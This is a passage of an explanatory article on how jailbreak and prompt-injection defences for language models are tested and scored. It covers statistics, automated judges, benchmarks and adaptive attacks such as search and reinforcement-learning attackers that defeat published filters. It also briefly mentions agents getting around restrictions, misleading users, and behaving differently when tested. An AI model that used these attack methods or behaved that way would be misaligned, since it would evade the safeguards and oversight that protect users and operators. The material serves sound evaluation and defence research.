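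The rule can also apply to people. In Anthropic's bounty programme, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak for the prototype. If each participant is one trial, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/183, or about 1.6%, so up to 16 of another 1,000 people with the same skills, time and rewards might succeed. The limit does not apply to more skilled attackers or to a different version of the filters.

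Comparisons based on few successes are similarly uncertain. To compare its newer filters with the older design, Anthropic counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which it defined as attacks that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would still produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats queries as independent, whereas attackers build on their earlier attempts.

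### How often filters refuse ordinary users

Anthropic tested the 2025 classifiers' effect on ordinary users with a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. That is poor evidence that the classifiers caused no extra refusals, because the sample was too small to measure such a rare event precisely. If Claude refused 1% of conversations without the classifiers, for instance, the margin of error on the difference between two independent samples of this size would be about 0.4 points, roughly the size of the increase Anthropic measured.

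In its 2026 paper, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system on production traffic (requests from real users). It measured this in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the filters scored requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a fall of about 87%.

However, the two figures measure different things. The older one is an increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, and the newer one is the share of requests that the filters flagged over a month. The same paper gives refusal rates on production traffic for all four designs, which allow a better comparison.

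| Design | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design, rebuilt) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% |

By this measure, the final system flagged about a third less than the rebuilt 2025 design, but more than the two designs in between. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the designs protected different Claude models.

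The 0.05% is also not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that were flagged, because some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%.

An average over all traffic can still hide a high rate of false blocks for a few users. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry and all the false blocks fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filters wrongly blocked 5% of chemistry requests. Anthropic found that its 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

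### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 500 | 595 |
| Allowed | 5 | 999,400 | 999,405 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 595 blocks are correct, a precision of 16%. The filter rarely makes a mistake about a harmless request, but it sees 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. If h is the harmful share of traffic, then

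precision = (true positive rate × h) / (true positive rate × h + false positive rate × (1 − h))

The same filter would have a precision of 66% if 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, and about 2% if only ten were. A developer that tests a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts will therefore see far higher precision than an operator will in live traffic.

An operator who announced 595 "attacks blocked" would be counting 500 innocent requests as attacks. Staff could correct the count by reviewing every block, but to calculate the blocking rate they would also need the total number of harmful requests. That total includes the five the filter missed, which look just like the other requests it allowed.

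The number of blocks is also a poor guide to the filter's quality. If the filter caught only half of the harmful requests, it would block 550 requests instead of 595, and ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide the difference.

The staff could look for misses by reviewing a random sample of allowed requests. If they read 1,000 and found nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the allowed requests, or about 3,000, could still be harmful. The filter has caught 95 harmful requests, so its true blocking rate could be as low as 3%. To show that it missed only a handful, the staff would need to read hundreds of thousands of requests and recognise every harmful one.

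Developers can calculate a blocking rate in a test because they know how many attacks they sent. In live traffic, they can count and review blocks, but they don't know the total number of attacks. Persistent attackers also make the count harder to interpret, since someone who fails 19 times and then succeeds adds 19 blocks to it.

### How judges change the result

A test also needs a way to decide whether each attack succeeded, and when there are thousands of answers, a program usually does this. The simplest kind checks whether an answer begins with a standard refusal phrase and counts the attack as successful if it does not. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a user asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent, and the model warned parents to keep detergent away from children. This kind of program counted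 the answer as a successful jailbreak because it did not open with a recognised refusal phrase.

Judges that are language models can read the whole answer, but they make mistakes. In another example from Davis and colleagues, a model was asked to help secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's devices. It instead gave advice on investigating a compromised wallet, and the judge counted this as a success because the topic was similar.

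In 2024, Alexandra Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark aimed at what they called empty jailbreaks, in which a model appears to comply but gives little or no useful help. Its judge uses a written rubric that, according to Davis and colleagues, covers whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack therefore needs to get a substantive answer to score highly.

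A rubric does not make all judges agree. Davis and colleagues ran several attacks on the small model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using three judge models and several ways of judging. These were the success rates for one attack that requires access to the target model's internals:

| Method of judging | Qwen 3.5 9B as judge | Ministral 3 8B as judge | Gemma 4 12B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% |
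| StrongREJECT rubric | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Semantic reconstruction | 48% | 36% | 42% |

When the judge models were asked only whether the answer complied with the request, the attack's measured success rate was almost zero with one judge and almost 100% with another. Each judge model also took part in the attack, so some of the variation may come from differences between attack runs. All three judges were small, and larger ones might agree more.

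The third method in the table is Davis and colleagues' own. A language model reads only the answer and infers what request it would satisfy. In another call, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. If the bookshop's assistant had answered "It was the doctor", the reconstructed request might be "Who is the murderer?", while a decoy might ask who found the body. The judge compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. A refusal gives the model no information for reconstructing the request, so the attack counts as a failure.

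This method almost never scores a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was at most 0.012 for ordinary refusals and about 0.43 for answers that people had judged substantively helpful. The StrongREJECT rubric had an average error of about 0.30 on refusals because it gave many of them partial scores. Davis and colleagues warn against relying on their method alone to certify a model as safe.

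*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on about 6,600 answers from four open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy also depended on the model under attack. When attackers made harmful requests directly, one judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

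These results probably make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But the flagged answers matter most for an attack success rate, because a tester would otherwise count them as successes.

Judge errors are especially damaging when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attack that collects 10,000 harmless answers to a request will produce about ten false successes, and a tester who requires only one success will record the request as answered. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for such errors by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of judge-reported successes that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the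 lowest after correction. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the same wrong verdict.

### What counts as enough help

Even a judge that never misreads an answer needs a rule for partial help. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated answers on five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and the paper counts the top three as harmful. The lowest of these three includes incomplete instructions with serious caveats. The labellers considered whether the model had tried to help, so code that would not run could still count as harmful.

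Anthropic judged answers by how much information they contained. For each question, a language model listed key facts from the answers of a model without refusal training, and a grader checked how many of them the attacker had obtained. In the bounty programme, an answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's average answer. In the automated test, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in the unrestricted model's answers and at least two harmful topics. It also had to pass checks that it was not a refusal and that it answered the question.

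The choice of cut-off made a large difference. When Anthropic required half the detail of the unrestricted model's answers, nine reports in the bounty programme answered more than six of the ten questions. When it required similar detail, no report answered more than five. Anthropic also found that some attackers had obtained very long answers that earned points through sheer length, and believes many of these were much less useful than their scores suggest.

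In the public demonstration, Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. A later review found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. These figures measure how often the grader failed, but they do not establish that the answers it passed would have helped anyone make a weapon.

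### When two success rates can be compared

A judge has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of its own. Its true positive rate is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. If the true attack success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result of a test with one answer per request is

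reported rate = judge's true positive rate × α + judge's false positive rate × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the test reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures. A judge with the same overall accuracy on both systems can therefore make equally vulnerable systems look different.

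When successes are rare, the judge's false positives can account for most of the reported rate. A reported 4.4% could come from a true rate of 1% if the judge recognised 90% of successes but wrongly counted 3.5% of failures as successes. It could also come from a true rate of 8.8% if the judge missed half of the successes and never counted a failure as one. These error rates are invented, but they show that a margin of 0.4 points describes only part of the uncertainty.

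The choice of judge can even change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attack success rates were 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge based on fixed rules. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet appeared safer instead.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a tester should check that two rates are meant to measure the same thing before comparing them. A jailbreak study that compares the best of 392 answers with a single answer makes the same kind of mistake as a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. The tester should therefore specify what counts as success, what kinds of forbidden request the test represents, and what resources and how many tries the attacker has.

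The tester then needs to check that the prompts and the judge measure that quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many prompts in a well-known jailbreak study were not requests for anything forbidden. One was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They considered only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's rules, seven to be borderline and two to be harmless. A model that answers the harmless ones is behaving correctly, but the test counts its answers as successful attacks.

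Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that testers publish the judge's error rates separately for each target system and each attack method, and correct for large differences. They do not ask this of red teams that only want to find out whether a flaw exists, because those teams need one confirmed example rather than a success rate.

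## Static tests with fixed sets of prompts

A static test starts with a list of requests that the system should refuse. Testers usually insert these into known jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts that can hold any request, and add harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones. They send every prompt to the system, have a judge mark each answer, and calculate the scores.

For the bookshop's assistant, a tester might write 50 requests for novels' endings and send each one as written and in four templates, which makes 250 attack prompts. The tester might also send 100 harmless questions about the same novels. If 30 attacks succeed and the assistant refuses five harmless questions, the attack success rate is 12% and the false positive rate is 5%.

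The settings of a test also affect the scores, so two testers could get very different results from the same prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested five guardrail models on the same 1,445 prompts with seven versions of the surrounding instructions. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 49% to 69%.

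### From HarmBench to the current sets

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers common lists of forbidden requests for comparing attacks and defences. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Another set, XSTest, tests for needless refusals.

In 2024, developers rarely reported results on the same test sets. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety test sets published since 2018, and testers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. The Stanford University project ran five sets, including HarmBench and XSTest, on 24 models.

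Researchers still used JailbreakBench in late 2025, and Anthropic used OR-Bench to limit needless refusals by its 2025 classifiers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, supplied the requests for a large comparison in April 2026. The testing company Gray Swan has a newer suite, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the probability of compromise across 15 indirect prompt injection attacks was 94.3% for one Nvidia model and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such a figure could be an average over the attacks or the chance that at least one of them works, and these two measures can differ greatly.

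Test sets also become less useful over time. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects its users, lists saturation among the common problems. A set is saturated when the right answers are so easy that leading models get nearly the same scores.

### Comparing versions and catching old flaws

A static test takes little effort to repeat and needs no skilled attackers, so a developer can run it after every change to a model or filter. Because each version receives the same prompts, the developer can also compare results prompt by prompt.

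Suppose an update reduces the bookshop assistant's failures from 30 to 20. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old version failed, and c the number on which only the new version failed. McNemar's test, which the guardrail study used to compare its models, calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. An update that fixed 12 failures and introduced two new ones would give 7.1, which is good evidence of improvement. One that fixed 25 and introduced 15 would give only 2.5. Both updates leave 20 failures, but the second broke 15 cases that used to pass, and the developer can examine each of them.

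This makes static tests well suited to detecting when a repaired flaw has returned, as regression tests do for ordinary software. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this use for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as when an agent gets around restrictions or misleads its users. When the company identifies a failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and runs them on later models. It finds some of these failures with auditor agents, which are AI systems that search for misbehaviour and adapt their attempts to the model's responses.

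A static test can rank models correctly even if it misjudges how often they fail. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about what a test was for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they ignored warnings. Still, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use.

### From a good score to a claim of robustness

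A claim of robustness is harder to support than a comparison because it covers attacks outside the test set. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A static test measures how a system responds to certain prompts under certain settings. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses the term "external validity" for whether a result carries over to other settings. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the tested settings.

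The guardrail study of November 2025 tested ten openly available models on 1,300 public prompts and on 145 new prompts they were unlikely to have seen. The models were three versions of LlamaGuard, two each of ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian, and one each of Qwen3Guard, Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety and Allen AI's WildGuard. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a collection of harmless conversations. The new prompts mostly presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research.

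Accuracy fell for all nine models in the study's comparison. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell furthest, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Part of the fall has nothing to do with new attacks. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A guardrail that allowed everything would therefore have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The study's totals for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to separate this effect from the rest:

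| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The last two columns are ranges because the totals do not determine how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right. The study's listed sources add up to 100 more harmless prompts than its stated total, and the calculation uses the stated total.

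Qwen3Guard-8B caught about nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so its lower accuracy reflects a real drop in detection. LlamaGuard-3-8B was weak on both groups, catching about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each. Its measured accuracy still fell by half because harmless prompts had raised its score on the public set.

A filter that performs poorly on familiar attacks has little room to do worse on new ones, so a small gap alone is not a reason to recommend it. The study nevertheless proposes judging guardrails mainly by how small this gap is, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. That model caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard-8B, but it missed half of the public ones, misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts, and in 11% of cases wrote a substantive answer when its task was only to classify the prompt.

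With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's result. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern because they came from the study itself, which acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. All were single messages in English. The study also left out commercial filters such as Anthropic's because their terms of service restrict such testing.

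Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the new prompts asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Allowing this question was arguably correct, but the study presents the question as an attack that guardrails fail to detect. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they could all have applied a rule that was too strict.

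### The same requests in less explicit words

The guardrail study used different requests for its public and new prompts, so the new ones may have been harder for several reasons. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) kept the requests the same and changed their presentation. A language model rewrote harmful requests from AILuminate in five styles from literature and scholarship. Each rewrite included a task, such as interpreting a text, that would lead the tested model to the forbidden information without openly asking for it.

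The study covered 31 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%. Success rates ranged from 37% for the least effective style to 65% for the most effective. Requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 57% of the time.

The developers' results differed widely. Rewritten requests succeeded 17% of the time against Anthropic's models, about 42% against OpenAI's and over 65% against those of several other developers. Compared with the original requests, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Anthropic and 72.5 points for Moonshot AI. These differences were not apparent from the average blocking rate on the original requests, which was about 96%.

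Each attack was a single message written without knowledge of the target's safeguards, and the same rewriting process was used for every model. The results therefore do not depend on a skilled attacker studying one system. But Galisai and colleagues tested the models through the developers' public interfaces, so a refusal could have come from the model or from a filter around it.

The judging leaves some doubt about the exact figures. Three language models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and people reviewed only the cases that had no clear majority or were flagged as uncertain. An answer could count as unsafe if it engaged with the request and offered advice, even if the advice would not help a criminal. The judges, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were also related to some of the models under test. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance warns against letting a model grade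 itself or related models. However, Moonshot's models had the largest rise of all, whereas bias towards related models should have made them look safer.

Rewriting a prompt can also change the request itself. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 55%, because it would normally make attacks less successful, as it probably did with some prompts in Anthropic's bounty programme. The added tasks are a more likely explanation. They both removed the explicit wording and gave the models something complicated to do, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

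### Telling good scores from real improvement

When published test prompts enter a classifier's training data, its score on them can rise without any gain in robustness. This can happen by accident, because developers collect text from the internet and public datasets, which may include the prompts or copies of them. The classifier then learns to classify those particular texts as harmful but may learn little about similar ones.

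Many published prompts state the harmful aim in plain words, so a filter can score well by reacting to those words. Such a filter may miss a request that expresses the same aim differently, and it may block a harmless question that contains the same words.

A tester can find out which explanation applies by varying the age and the wording of the prompts separately. The table gives invented blocking rates for three filters that do equally well on a published set.

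| Prompts | Filter that has memorised the set | Filter that reacts to explicit words | Filter that recognises the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, explicit | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| New, explicit | 60% | 97% | 97% |
| New, indirect | 35% | 35% | 93% |
| Harmless, in the same indirect style | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The new explicit prompts show whether a filter has memorised the published ones, provided the two sets match in topic, length and bluntness. The new indirect prompts show whether the filter depends on explicit words, and the harmless prompts show whether it blocks anything in an unusual style. Without the harmless prompts, a developer could get an excellent score on the rewritten AILuminate requests with a filter that blocks all discussion of literature.

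Neither study settles which explanation applies. Galisai and colleagues wrote no new explicit requests, and the guardrail study had only about 20 among its 145 new prompts, too few for a reliable comparison. The guardrail study mainly compared published prompts, many of them explicit, with new indirect ones, so the gap could also come from the change in style. The paper says it cannot prove that any model had trained on the test material.

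Its results suggest that publishing prompts does not by itself make them easy to block. Across all ten guardrails, 46% of the harmful prompts in one public collection of jailbreaks got through, as did 45% of those in another. Of the blunter requests from JailbreakBench, between 8% and 24% got through, depending on the category. All three sets were public, so the difference is probably due in large part to how explicit the requests were, unless developers had trained more heavily on JailbreakBench.

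With an open model, a tester can check for memorisation more directly by measuring how well the model predicts the text of each prompt. If it predicts the published prompts much better than new ones of the same kind, it was probably trained on them. Developers can also keep part of a test set private, but that part becomes less informative each time they use its results to adjust the system.

This can happen even if no test prompt ever enters the training data. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training, all with a true attack success rate of 5%, and tests each on 200 prompts. If the measurement errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically have a measured rate of 2% to 3%. A developer who releases that version and publishes its score will report about half the true rate because of selection alone. Retesting that version on different prompts would correct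 the error.

The rewritten AILuminate requests are also a fixed set, which Galisai and colleagues have made public. A future model may do well on them because its developers trained it on requests disguised as literature. A tester would then need to try another style to find out whether the improvement was general.

### Anthropic's guidance of November 2026

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) draws recommendations from the company's own testing. It describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and notes that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests that people designed.

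In its guidance, Anthropic warns against relying on refusal rates alone. A model that refused every question about suicide would have a perfect refusal rate, but it would fail people who needed support or directions to human help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also considers a flat refusal rarely appropriate in biology and cybersecurity. It wants models to help with legitimate requests in these fields while withholding operational details that could enable harm. It also wants testers to measure both harmful compliance and needless refusals.

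The objection is weaker for a narrow runtime filter. If a filter exists only to stop instructions for chemical weapons, a block is the right result for nearly every prompt on the harmful list.

Anthropic also asks for tests with several turns, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may, in the company's words, "respond inappropriately by the fifth". The newspaper Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intention to target vulnerable people.

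A tester could write out such a conversation in advance, but the script would stop making sense if the model gave an unexpected answer. Anthropic instead has another model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. This makes the evaluation dynamic, but also harder to repeat exactly, because each run can take a different course.

The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation, so scores from such tests can't be compared directly with single-message scores. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing at each reply, it would fail nearly 10% of five-reply conversations.

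Long conversations also make judging harder. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions that language models used as judges can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own developer. A judge may also rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore recommends checking automated judges against human experts before relying on their scores.

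It also asks testers to report statistical uncertainty. Its wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. By that standard, the 145 new prompts in the guardrail study were too few. Even a test with 100 conversations can reveal only large differences. If a model fails 10% of them, the margin of error is about six points, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a model that fails 7%.

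## Dynamic tests by attackers who adapt

Researchers use the word "dynamic" for at least three kinds of test. The simplest is a longer conversation in which the attacker reacts to each answer. For example, a bookshop customer who asks how a novel ends and gets a refusal might chat about its characters for a while and then ask again. He can do this without knowing anything about the filters.

In an automated search, a program instead of a person writes many versions of a request, scores the system's response to each and builds on the best ones. Researchers often take such a program from earlier work and run it unchanged on every system they test.

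In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack around how the particular defence works. If the customer knows that the shop's output filter checks only English text, he will ask for the ending in French. He can still use a long conversation or a search program, but he uses it to exploit a weakness he already knows about.

A filter's result in one kind of test is a poor guide to its results in others. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods, then checks the model's answer. With the small model ChatGLM3-6B as the target, the filter caught every prompt built on two well-known role-play templates, but only 76% and 78% of the prompts from two search programs. Even those figures may overstate the filter's robustness, because the programs had searched for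 prompts that worked on the chat model, not ones that got past the filter.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Security researchers likewise assume that attackers know how other defences work. A design is hard to hide for long, because companies publish papers, employees change jobs and attackers learn from a system's responses. If a defence passes a test only because the attacker doesn't know its design, the result can stop holding as soon as attackers learn it.

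An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it slightly, often too little for a person to notice. One proposed remedy was a second program that detects altered images, much as a runtime filter detects jailbreaks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten such detection methods. They showed that an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

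In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that some defences seemed strong only because they disrupted the calculation that standard attacks use to find effective changes to an input. Attackers who worked around the disruption could still succeed. By 2020 many developers were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke a series of these defences with more carefully designed attacks. Readers therefore need details of the attack to judge a developer's statement that a defence has passed an adaptive test.

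Algorithms that need little compute find successful attacks on image classifiers far more reliably than people do. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often succeed where programs fail. A tester therefore can't treat the failure of the best available algorithm as good evidence that the model is robust.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Carlini and Tramèr returned to the subject in *The Attacker Moves Second*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that developers of defences for language models had forgotten the lessons of earlier work on images. Most tested their defences on fixed lists of old prompts or with general-purpose search programs given little computing power. To show how much this mattered, the researchers attacked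 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

The attacks fell into four families. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a prompt would help the attack succeed, so they need full access to the model. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model tries prompts and receives a score for each, and training updates its weights to raise its scores. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In the search attack, a language model proposes new versions of its earlier attempts, and a second model rates how close each came to success. The fourth was human red teaming, in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

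For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table gives the success rate of one automated attack on each defence. The model under attack was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters. The rates for Prompt Sandwiching, Protect AI and Prompt Guard were four or five percentage points higher with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

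| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction, tuned on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
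| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
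| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original type of test where they could. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the others against prompt injections. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. One of their automated attackers did this against StruQ, which raised the attacker's score without providing evidence about the defence.

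The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and in 95% when the attacker had the paper and the code. Persistence alone therefore accounted for most of the successes, and knowing the design removed most of the remaining protection.

The attack on Data Sentinel shows that stopping a test early can make a vulnerable defence look robust. At first the attacking model's attempts all failed and its scores stayed low. Partway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly until it had one that exploited details of the defence's mechanism.

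### What happened to the four filters

Three of the filters, Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. Nasr and colleagues put each filter in front of an AI agent that handled tasks such as email, messaging and travel booking. An attack succeeded if instructions hidden in the agent's material made the agent carry out the attacker's task. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, and it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

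| Filter | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts before success, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

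The "standard attack" is a fixed template that comes with the test. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced its success rate, so the adaptive attacks had no strong filter to defeat in this setting. PIGuard fits the paper's argument much better, because it stopped every standard attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones.

PIGuard was also the only filter that clearly reduced the search's success rate with both models. But the agent completed just over half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it, so some of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would do as well if an operator tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

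GPT-5 Mini's static result was also misleading. Without any filter, the model resisted the standard attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. With Protect AI, the search succeeded in 81% of cases, but the researchers left out some tasks for that filter only, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

A test that allows too few attempts can understate how often an attack succeeds. Half of the successful searches against PIGuard needed at least 46 attempts. If the researchers had stopped at 45, they would have measured a success rate of no more than about 36%, instead of 71%.

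### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people directly with the search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The participants together usually needed fewer attempts than the search.

This is partly because so many people took part. Up to about 500 people worked on a scenario, while the search was run only once, and its results varied a good deal between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So a skilled person and a good program may be about equally effective, but a large group of people finds more than either.

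The participants did not know which defences, if any, were in place, so by a strict definition their attacks were not adaptive. They did adapt to what they observed, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which is more than most real attackers would see.

The competition also shows that an average over submissions can be a poor measure of robustness. With Protect AI in front of GPT-5, the share of submissions that succeeded rounded to 0.0%, yet the paper reports that participants beat every challenge. For five of the six models in the Prompt Guard challenge, the share was higher with the filter than without it. This is probably because the two versions attracted different people, or because participants reused what had worked in one version when they tried the other. The filter itself is unlikely to have made attacks easier.

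### Was the test too hard?

One objection to these tests is that a real attacker does not usually receive a filter's confidence score. An attacker who sees the score can tell when an attempt came close and build on it, while a plain refusal gives them much less to work with. Nasr and colleagues defend their generous assumptions by arguing that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the limits of one attacker. They also point out that people succeeded with less information. The objection is weakest for filters that anyone can download, because an attacker can run a copy and read the scores. It is stronger for a filter that runs only on its developer's servers, such as Model Armor.

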